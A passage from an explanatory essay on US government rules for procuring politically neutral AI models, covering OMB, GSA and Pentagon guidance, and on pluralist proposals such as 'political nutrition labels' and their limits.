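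The order also forbids developers to encode partisan judgements *intentionally*, unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. That wording is more lenient toward a slant that a model picked up from unedited web text than toward one that a developer put there, even if the answers are the same. It nearly makes it procurement policy that pretraining adds no values. A developer who deliberately corrected an inherited slant could be at greater risk of violating the order than one who left it alone. Companies can still comply by publishing documents such as system prompts and evaluations.

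Later guidance has focused more on documentation. As head of the White House budget office, Vought (2025) set out the detailed rules in December 2025 in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Sellers must provide usage policies, summary documents about the model, user guides and a way to report biased answers. Agencies may ask for more, including the results of tests with pairs of political prompts. Vought restated the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI", though the order still contains them. His rules expire after two years unless his office extends them. The Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions for its own purchases in May 2026.

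The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, first proposed a stricter contract clause. According to Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026), the March 2026 draft would have let the government run automated checks and suspend models that broke the principles. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported the revised clause on 1 October, with mandatory use from 19 October. FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’* explains that contractors now have to make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. But the government can still ask for documents about the original principles and test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that nobody has clarified what that phrase means.

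Harper (2026) reported on October 23, in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, that the Pentagon had sent its acquisition leaders its own guidance on the two principles that month. Agencies were therefore still working out how to apply the order more than a year after it was issued.

### Several models instead of one

Pluralists respond to the lack of an agreed neutral point by arguing that models don't each need to be neutral if users can compare several and know where each one stands, as newspaper readers can. For example, one developer could balance its model's answers on genetically modified food by public opinion and another by scientific opinion, and each could say so. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that would list a model's leanings on different kinds of issue, with separate labels for different countries.

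Using such labels would be more honest than claiming neutrality, but it might not protect users much. Fisher and colleagues cite research in which models swayed people's political decisions even when those people knew the models were biased. They also note that people prefer models that agree with them, which means many users would probably choose a model that shares their views and never consult the others.

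Variety alone doesn't produce balance either. Fisher and colleagues define neutrality through diversity as a variance between models' answers that exceeds some threshold. On a scale from −10 (left) to 10 (right), three models at −9, −5 and −1 have a variance of 10.7, although all three lean left. Three models at −1, 0 and 1 have a variance of only 0.7, so they are less neutral by this definition. A better definition would also compare the models' positions with a stated range of opinion, but someone would again have to choose that range.

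Real variety among models is also hard to get, because few organisations can afford to pretrain a large model, and those that do use similar text. The four pretraining corpora that Ceron and colleagues examined had nearly the same pattern of leanings on policy issues. Post-training one base model into several assistants with declared viewpoints would cost far less than pretraining several models. But the assistants would all start with the same associations from pretraining, and if Barnhart and colleagues are right, ordinary post-training would barely change some of them, such as those about dialect.
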